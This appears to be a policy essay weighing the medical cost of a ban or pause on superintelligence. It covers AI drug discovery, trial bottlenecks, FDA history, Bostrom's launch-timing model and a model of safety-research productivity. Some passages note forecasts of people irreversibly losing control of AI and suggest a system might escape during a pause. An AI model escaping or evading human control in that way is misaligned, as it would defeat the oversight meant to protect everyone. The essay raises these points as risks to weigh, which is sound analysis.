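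Other AI-discovered drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics's treatment for ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, never got past an early trial.

The overall success rates are hard to interpret. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, where researchers mainly check safety, a rate well above average. But only about 40% passed phase 2, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, which was no better than usual according to the analysis. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase 2 rate of 45% for AI-focused companies and 29% for the industry. The two AI figures are close, so the sources disagree mainly about how often ordinary drugs pass phase 2.

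About 12% of drug candidates win approval, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If the more favourable comparison is right, and AI raises the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 45% with everything else unchanged, about 19% would win approval. But Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate, because too few have finished late trials.

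In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, a general-purpose model, had designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets (Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas*). That is 27%, and Anthropic considers 10–15% typical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. However, no human team attempted the same targets with the same tools, and nobody tested whether the proteins could treat anything.

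Anthropic has also publicised several drug projects that used Claude, and Inc. Russia describes them. The only employee of the start-up Mithril Medicine used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He went from an idea for treating muscular dystrophy to promising results in mice in under 18 months, but human trials can't start before late 2028. At another company, Claude drafted a regulatory document in four hours instead of about three months. Anthropic presumably chose its best examples, but they suggest that general models can save time on many small tasks that specialised models can't do.

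### Testing as the bottleneck

In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, as MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) recounts. Thayer says Americans are entitled to ask, two years later, which diseases AI has cured. It has cured none, but the question is a little unfair because Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of what he called powerful AI, and he thought 2026 was about the earliest that could happen.

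AI is nowhere near accelerating medicine tenfold yet. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the study's most optimistic estimate is that AI could multiply scientific output by 16, but that current technology about doubles output in computational fields, and that laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry.

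The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly spent the time on more research, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results. The scientists estimated their own savings, and many of the study's researchers work for a company that sells AI, so the seven hours may be an overestimate. The backlog is easier to believe because it doesn't make AI look more useful.

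Whether slow testing reduces a ban's harm to patients depends on why testing is slow. If each trial takes a long time, delaying discovery by a year still delays treatment by a year. But if laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, a year without new ones may do very little harm. A laboratory that tests 100 candidates a year and has 300 waiting would still test 100. Patients would lose only if the missing candidates were better than the ones in the queue, which they might well be, since more capable AI is meant to produce better ideas.

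Testing also limits how much AI can speed up medicine. Developing a drug can take 15 years, as Bilodeau notes. If five of those years come before human trials and AI cuts them to six months, development still takes ten and a half years, which is only about 1.4 times faster. A tenfold speedup would mean developing a drug in 18 months, but rentosertib's current trial alone treats each patient for 12 months.

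Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He is right about the statistics, since researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect that is twice as large. But however well a drug works, researchers need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

AI might also replace some of the testing. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, ran simulated trials of several drugs before the real results came out, and predicted five of six correctly. The sample is small, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The chemist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai that there are good models of atoms and proteins but no good ones of patients.

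The treatments that could prevent the most deaths would slow or reverse ageing, but AI's results in this area come from laboratory cells and animals. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, used AI to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into something like stem cells. Cells given the new proteins produced more than 50 times as much of certain markers of that change as cells given the originals. Nobody knows whether the new proteins would make a person live longer, and finding out could take years. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug that might slow ageing, would follow about 3,000 people for six years.

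A radical treatment would be much easier to test. Among 10,000 people aged 60 in a rich country, very roughly 100 die each year. If a treatment gave them a 20-year-old's risk, about seven would die. A one-year trial could easily detect that difference, although it could not show that the effect lasts. Testing therefore limits the modest drugs AI is producing now much more than it would limit the rejuvenation Bostrom imagines, if AI can invent it.

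### What stricter drug rules cost and prevented

Drug regulation provides better evidence on delay. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, as well as that they were safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate that companies would have launched roughly 40 new drugs a year without the law. They actually launched about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones, and estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

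Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had already been falling, and not only in America. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain over the 1960s. If America would have had Britain's decline anyway, regulation explains a further halving, which is still a large effect.

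The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell made "drug lag" a familiar phrase by listing drugs that British patients could get years before Americans. One was practolol, a heart drug that he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Americans had gone without the drug's benefits but had also avoided these injuries. Other heart drugs of the same type did prove to save lives, so Wardell was probably right that the delay led to deaths, even though practolol was an unlucky example.

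Thalidomide is the best-known example of a drug whose harm was limited by drug rules. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. She did so before the 1962 law, using the FDA's older power to demand evidence of safety, so her decision is little evidence for the new requirement to prove that drugs worked. Better evidence comes from the FDA's review of about 3,400 products approved under the old rules, in which the agency found more than 1,000 ineffective.

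In 1992 the FDA began charging companies fees and using the money to hire reviewers. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the quicker approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe had led to the loss of at most 56,000. By these estimates, the gain was at least two and a half times the loss.

These studies support the argument by opponents of a ban that caution can kill more people than haste. But the FDA was delaying finished drugs for patients whom doctors could identify, whereas a ban on advanced AI would delay a tool for finding drugs, and nobody can say which drugs an untrained model would have found. Patients can also sometimes get around a national delay by going abroad, which they could not do under a worldwide ban on superintelligence. An American eye surgeon who writes as thelasikdoc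 says that Canadian and European surgeons were using a type of laser years before the FDA approved it in 1995. He later flew to the Dominican Republic to practise with a new lens that American patients were still waiting for.

### Three views of the medical cost

Castro thinks a ban would sacrifice cures to avoid speculative dangers. He argues that more capable AI could accelerate medical breakthroughs, and that safety research should continue alongside it. An earlier ITIF statement, *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), adds that today's systems are already driving breakthroughs in medicine. That is a good reason not to ban today's systems, but neither bill sets out to ban them as a whole. To show that a ban on superintelligence would forfeit cures, Castro needs evidence that future systems would find treatments that existing ones can't. So far he is relying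 on a prediction about what AI might become, and he objects when his opponents do the same.

A reply to Miotti (2026), in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that an AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine, so banning the AI would remove the defence along with the threat. This is a serious objection to the bills' restrictions on dangerous biological skills. Its weakness is that a vaccine needs trials and factories, whereas someone can release a virus as soon as they have made it.

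ControlAI and many signatories of the 2025 Statement believe that society can give up superintelligence and keep specialised medical AI. The Statement begins by saying that AI tools could bring great gains in health. On this view, a system that helps cancer patients needs to be very good at biology, but doesn't need to be able to run a company, break into a bank or design its own successor.

Thayer proposes that frontier AI developers commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that they use less than 40% to run their systems for customers, and that most of the rest goes towards AI that builds its own successors. He also proposes that Trump direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science, to cure cancer before his term ends. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

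Thayer's proposal is attractive because it would reduce a dangerous kind of research without a ban. But a company could reach 75% by serving more chatbots and advertisements, without helping cancer researchers. Thayer believes computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, but most of the evidence is against this. Rentosertib, a drug that already exists, will still be in its trial when Trump's term ends in January 2029. Computing power could shorten the search for cancer drugs, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

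A pause could also redirect computing power to medicine. If companies had to stop training new frontier models, they would have many idle chips, which they could rent to medical researchers who use existing models.

### Could specialised systems deliver the same gains?

Specialised systems have a better record so far than general-purpose ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize. The drugs rentosertib and zasocitinib both predate GPT-4. Specialised models also tend to need less computation. ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the American bill's threshold.

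But scientists increasingly use the two kinds of AI together. Codreanu and colleagues examined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised models. They found that scientists use general models for analysis, programming and writing, and specialised ones for predictions and data in a particular field. Each kind makes the other more useful. In Anthropic's protein experiment, for example, Claude decided where to bind each target, and specialised programs generated the designs. If a law froze general models at their present level, specialised ones would keep improving, but researchers would get less out of them than they could with better general models.

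The loss would be greatest in work that crosses fields. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would usually take a team weeks or months. A protein model can't do that, because it can't analyze papers or select a disease mechanism to study.

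It is less clear that general intelligence would solve the problem of testing. A model of the human body good enough to replace some trials might be a specialised system, trained on medical records, scans and blood tests. If the main obstacle is that nobody has collected the right data, a superintelligence would have to wait for them too. If the data already exist and humans aren't clever enough to interpret them, superintelligence could make an enormous difference, and a ban would do great harm. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer probably varies by disease.

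Supporters of a ban can therefore reasonably claim that specialised systems and existing general models would preserve most of the medical progress AI is likely to make in the next few years. They can't promise the same for more distant advances. Someone who thinks AI could prevent 1% of deaths may lose little by relying on specialised tools, but anyone who expects it to prevent 90% is imagining an AI scientist far better than any human, which a ban would forbid people to build.

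A government that imposed a pause could recover some of the lost time by funding more laboratories and clinical trials, where the backlog is. Opponents would reply that it could do this without a pause and save even more people, and they would be right unless the pause also prevents something worse than the delay.

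## Weighing lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe

A ban that delays medicine can still save lives on balance if it makes a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. Weighing the delay against the risk requires estimating how many years people would gain from a successful superintelligence and how much safer each year of waiting would make it, and deciding whose lives count. In February 2026, Bostrom published a long attempt at this comparison. He concluded that even a high probability of catastrophe may be worth accepting, which surprised people who knew his work because he had spent much of his career warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

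### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which implies that people are safe as long as nobody pulls the trigger. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation could kill her within hours, but without it she will die somewhat later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

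The analogy depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Those people will all die eventually, but humanity could continue after them. An impersonal view also counts future people whose existence depends on the choice. Someone who holds this view would think a failed launch far worse than eight billion ordinary deaths. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view out of his calculations.

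His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, the rejuvenation treatments he hopes for keep everyone's chance of dying at about 1 in 1,400 a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

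where P is the catastrophe probability. This holds whenever P is below about 97%. If success only raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be about 33%.

The general formula uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance per year that a living person dies. When the hazard is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard. Let m0 be the hazard before a successful launch and m1 the hazard afterwards, and let q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

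P < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Making life twice as good raises the limit from 33% to 67% when people gain 20 years, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% when they gain centuries.

The limit depends mostly on whether 1,400 years is realistic. If a successful superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering those years, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could expect 176 years on average and the limit would fall to 77%. Bostrom told readers online that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise despite a large risk. He also said the model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

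### When waiting pays

A patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of a better surgeon. People could likewise wait while safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous, but some would die in the meantime.

Take a catastrophe probability of 20%, and compare launching today with launching in a year. In the model, 1 person in 40 dies during the year. Each of them would have had an 80% chance of another 1,400 years, so the loss, averaged over the whole population, is

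1/40 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years.

But nearly everyone gets a year of ordinary life before facing the risk, which reduces the loss to about 27 years. Each percentage point by which research cuts the probability of catastrophe adds 14 years. The year's research therefore has to cut that probability by 27/14, or about 1.9 percentage points, to make the wait worthwhile.

In general, waiting pays as long as

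yearly fall in P > m0(1 − P) − m1.

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and P = 20%, the right-hand side is 0.0193, the same 1.9 points. At P = 80% it is only 0.4 points, because people who die waiting would have had a much smaller chance of benefiting. When P is above 97% it is negative, so waiting is better even if research achieves nothing. The launch-or-never model has the same threshold.

The rule also follows from the appendix to Bostrom's paper, which gives the expected years of remaining life if the launch happens at time t:

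E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the years they would have afterwards. E(t) rises with t exactly when P is falling by more than m0(1 − P) − m1 per year.

Bostrom assumes that research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. If r is the continuous rate of decline, the yearly fall is r × P, and waiting stops paying once P has fallen to

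(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, r is 0.105 and the stopping point is 18.6%. The risk takes about eight months to fall there from 20%, which matches the delay in Bostrom's table. The table below gives more of his results and the stopping points his formula implies.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Stop waiting when P falls to | Best delay if P starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
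|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects the 14.3 that Bostrom printed. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

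The longest delays are best when safety research is slow but still useful. If it is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for very little. More disturbingly, this measure implies that the slower a society is at reducing the risk, the more risk it should accept at launch. A society that can remove only 1% of the remaining risk each year does best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is 69%.

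### Discounting and caution

Many people care less about years in the distant future than about the next few, so Bostrom applies a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model then falls from 97% to 44%. At a 20% risk, a year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 1.3 percentage points, down from 1.9 without discounting. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

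The prospect of a better life after the launch weakens the case for waiting. If life would be twice as good, that 2.6-year delay disappears. If it would be much better still, discounting favors launching sooner, because waiting postpones the good years. But even an enormous improvement can't justify an immediate launch in every case, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In his main version, which is based on studies of how people value length of life, doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, as most people surely would. With these preferences and 10% yearly progress, the best delay is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts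 at 50%, assuming a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch.

He describes most of the delays in his models as modest, but 8.4 years is a long time in politics. Anyone who thinks the risk is 50% and that research reduces it by a tenth each year could cite his paper to support a moratorium until about 2035.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Until such a system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which of their findings will still apply. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work.

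He therefore lets the pace of research vary. Once the system exists, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% a year after that. These rates are illustrative. Under them, a 20% risk would fall to about 10.5% in the first 16 months, and much more slowly after that.

In one scenario, the system becomes available in five years, and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. The best pause once it is available is about nine months if the risk is 20% today and about 16 months if it is 50%. If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan in both cases would be to build it at once and then pause for 16 months, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

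He adds that testing the system repeatedly and launching when the results are good enough is better than setting a fixed date. In one of his scenarios, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years. In another, it delays the launch by a year and a half and cuts the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The model assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can use a late pause to study the finished system for years in complete safety. But a system dangerous enough to need a pause might escape during one. Pausing earlier in development may be safer, even if researchers learn less from it.

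Neither the American bill nor the British draft would produce the pause that Bostrom recommends. The American pause would begin as soon as the law took effect, and both laws would forbid building the system that he wants researchers to study at the end of development. A licence that allowed development but required long testing before release would come closer to his proposal.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could be worse than no pause. If it comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Officials might always find a reason to wait another year, especially if most of them are healthy. He also worries about work moving to less careful countries and about the powers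 a government would need to enforce the rules.

One of Bostrom's readers objected that several of these are ways a pause could fail, not reasons to avoid a successful one, and that a pause in 2026 is much less likely to be premature than one in 2023 would have been. The second point is persuasive, but the first is less useful to legislators, who have to vote on the pause they are likely to get. If a bill has a 30% chance of driving research underground, any estimate of how much safer it would make people should include that risk.

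### How many people die during a delay?

Bostrom's timing model exaggerates the deaths from a short delay because it assumes everyone has the same risk of dying at every age. If people have 40 years left on average, that assumption means 1 person in 40 dies each year, or about 208 million people in a world of 8.3 billion. By his own count of daily deaths, the real number is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The real rate is lower largely because many people are young and very unlikely to die soon.

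This doesn't affect the launch-or-never model, which needs only the average of 40 years. But it changes the timing rule a great deal. At the real death rate and P = 20%, a year of waiting has to cut the risk by

0.0075 × 0.8 − 1/1,400 = 0.0053,

or about half a percentage point, instead of 1.9. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the best delay from 20% rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be a little lower, because today's population would get older and die faster during the wait. Even so, most of the short delays in the table should be considerably longer, on Bostrom's own assumptions about everything else.

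People's interests also differ widely under real death rates. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,400, so she would lose almost nothing by waiting a year, and any reduction in the risk of catastrophe would make the wait worthwhile for her. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the year would cut a 20% risk of catastrophe by about eight percentage points.

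Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster than his main results suggest. One objection is that people who have reached 70 or so have already had a full life. He doubts that old people see it this way, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that they value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would want a 20-year-old to risk her life to extend it.

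### Who gets the extra years

The model assumes that everyone would have a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. Several of Bostrom's readers doubted that the owners of a superintelligence would share its benefits so widely. If only the richest 1% received the life-extending treatments, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25%. The 25% figure is also misleading, because the other 99% would be risking their lives and gaining nothing. The argument that a fast launch helps the poor and the sick therefore requires a plan for getting the treatments to them.

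Others feared outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. A 1% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary years are good would subtract 14 years from everyone's expectation. That loss is small compared with more than 1,000 expected years, but it is about a third of the 40 years people have now. It would matter most to someone who expects only modest medical gains from superintelligence.

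### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom's main results also assume that death rates stay the same until the launch. Medicine could lower them before then, with or without help from specialised AI, which would weaken the case for hurrying. If the annual risk of death in his model halved from 1 in 40 to 1 in 80, a year of waiting at P = 20% would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 1.9. If the annual risk of death fell to 1 in 1,400, the only reasons to launch at all would be impatience and the hope of a better life.

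Bostrom himself says that a longer wait is easier to justify if fewer people die during it. He imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with no more risk of death than they now face in ten. He also recalculates the best length of a pause, assuming that deaths fall sharply once a superintelligent system is ready. If the system were ready today and carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the best pause would lengthen from about 6 years to 18.

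He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader complained that he works through eight scenarios for safety research but treats the main alternative way of saving lives as a side calculation. The complaint is fair, and it matters more the further away superintelligence is. It's reasonable to ignore a rejuvenation treatment that might arrive in 2050 if you expect superintelligence by 2028, but not if you expect it in 2060.

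Brain preservation would also reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If doctors could preserve everyone who died during a delay, and half could eventually be revived, the loss would roughly halve. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks current methods may already be good enough, but almost nobody uses them.

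### Consent to the operation

A heart patient can decide for herself whether to have surgery, but no individual could decide whether to take part in the launch of superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of saying nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

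He doubts that they would get it. If someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd, and few would name even 1%. No pollster seems to have asked this. But in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, most Americans wanted developers to wait for scientists to agree on safety, which suggests that most would refuse for now.

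Responding to a similar objection online, Bostrom said that one can work out what would be good for a patient without claiming the right to decide for her. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it is less useful to legislators because they do have to decide for other people.

The demand for consent also raises a problem that Häggström does not discuss. A ban imposes a risk on dying people who would have accepted the gamble, and nobody proposes to ask for their consent. The best reason for treating the two risks differently is that voters can repeal a ban, while a catastrophe would leave no voters to reverse it. Repeal would not, however, help anyone who had died in the meantime.

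### People who don't exist yet

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom published the calculation that favours speed and postponed the one that would favour caution. Bostrom says that he originally planned to include both, but that the paper was getting too long and he might never write the second part.

There is a serious case for leaving out possible future people. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that deciding not to create a person who would have had a good life leaves nobody who exists worse off. But extinction seems bad for reasons beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time. One of Bostrom's readers imagined asking a politician about a world where everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end. He was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though there would be little wrong with it if only the welfare of existing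 people counted.

Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future generations. He is right, but this shows only that governments give future people less weight, not zero weight.

Bostrom himself had made an influential argument for counting future people in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The article concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space if it reduces existential risk by one percentage point. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The local supercluster of galaxies contains perhaps 10^13 stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only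 a small share of the possible future. If a settled future would last one billion years, arriving 10 million years late would lose 1% of it. One extra percentage point of existential risk would also lose 1% of it on average.

On the same assumptions, a one-year delay loses only a billionth of the future. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk of catastrophe by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point, whereas under the person-affecting model it would have to cut the risk by 1.9 points. No plausible change to discount rates or death rates makes nearly as much difference as this choice of model.

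The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom noted that people who take a person-affecting view have a reason to hurry, because those alive today can benefit only if they survive long enough. The 2026 paper develops that part of the argument in detail.

Even on an impersonal view, people should not delay superintelligence for ever, because it might help prevent a war or an engineered pandemic that could otherwise destroy humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI. If the other dangers had a combined 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation, and research removed 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch would be when the AI risk had fallen to about 1%. If research removed only 2% a year, it would be when the risk had fallen to nearly 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent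 could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found it worrying that it would be rational for selfish actors, who care about their own survival, to accept more risk.

Most people probably hold a view somewhere between these two. The reader who corrected the table also tested what would happen if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the delay would increase from eight months to 11 years, life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Parents who want their grandchildren to have children could find that worthwhile even if they don't care what happens in distant galaxies.

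### Wealth against extinction

Besides better medicine, people might weigh faster economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction, as the economist Charles Jones does in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

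For example, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, for a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%. Economists don't agree on how to choose between these assumptions, particularly for people many times richer than anyone alive.

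Jones finds that the planner should accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. This makes sense because a rich person gains little from more consumption but a lot from a longer life. People in rich countries therefore have only a weak economic argument for risking superintelligence unless they expect it to extend their lives. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones had argued that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, and may even do best to restrain growth.

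### How productive is safety research?

All the calculations about waiting depend on what safety research achieves during the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late.

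The numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Without any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. Since development may last at most 30 months, the regulator can enforce both the danger ceiling and the time limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

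The laboratory can come close to that minimum by working only on safety at first and then repeating its original development plan. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after waiting a year it needs only an eighth of its chips to build models as fast as it would have with half its chips at the start. It can use the rest for more safety research. With this policy, the laboratory is sure to keep both promises if research is at least 21% more productive than the minimum. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

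On these numbers, a one-year delay is worthwhile even from Bostrom's person-affecting point of view. At P = 75%, his rule justifies waiting a year if doing so cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, and Gan's policy cuts it by 67. People who disagree completely about the value of future generations could therefore support the same delay.

But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If research were a third as productive as the scenario assumes, meeting the ceiling would take more than 50 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its two promises. If research achieved nothing, people would die during the delay without anyone being made safer. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which is encouraging, but a regulator would still lack a figure for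 how much each month reduces the risk. The 75% is also a forecasters' judgment, so the contrast with 8% illustrates what productive research could achieve and does not predict the effect of a real pause.

The low-risk policy would also hurt medicine, because medical researchers are among the laboratory's customers. Customers would lose all of its services for the first two years and 13% of their value over five years. If safety research turned out to be as productive as the scenario assumes, a less restrictive policy would be enough. It would begin with seven and a half months of safety work, and customers would lose about 4% of the value over five years. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore help patients as well as regulators.

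In Gan's model, a pause removes the danger of training a stronger model, but existing models can still do harm, and a longer pause gives them more time to do it. The danger falls only if somebody uses the pause for safety research. Renting idle chips to medical researchers would save more of the patients whom a pause puts at risk, but then those chips would not be available for making superintelligence safer.

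## The argument for acting before harm is proven

Judging whether a delay is worthwhile requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can measure. Supporters of a ban argue that governments should act anyway, based on the precautionary principle, the rule that a government may guard against serious or irreversible harm before scientists have proved that it will happen. The principle has a weak form and a strong form, which lead to quite different laws.

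The weak form of the precautionary principle is only the claim that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government still has to show that its measure is worth the cost.

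The strong form makes whoever proposes an activity prove that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners set it out in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. American drug law has worked roughly this way since 1962.

Suppose experts test a new model and can't tell whether people could control it. Under the weak form, a government may restrict the model if it can make a reasonable case. Under the strong form, the model stays illegal until its developer settles the question.

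### Which form the 2026 proposals take

Most of the American proposals are fairly mild. Besides the Kill Switch Act, another bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, developers would also have to report critical incidents and undergo audits.

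| Proposal | What the law would require | Form of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep the ability to turn their systems off | Weak |
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Developers publish safety cases, report incidents and undergo audits | Weak, with some burden on developers |
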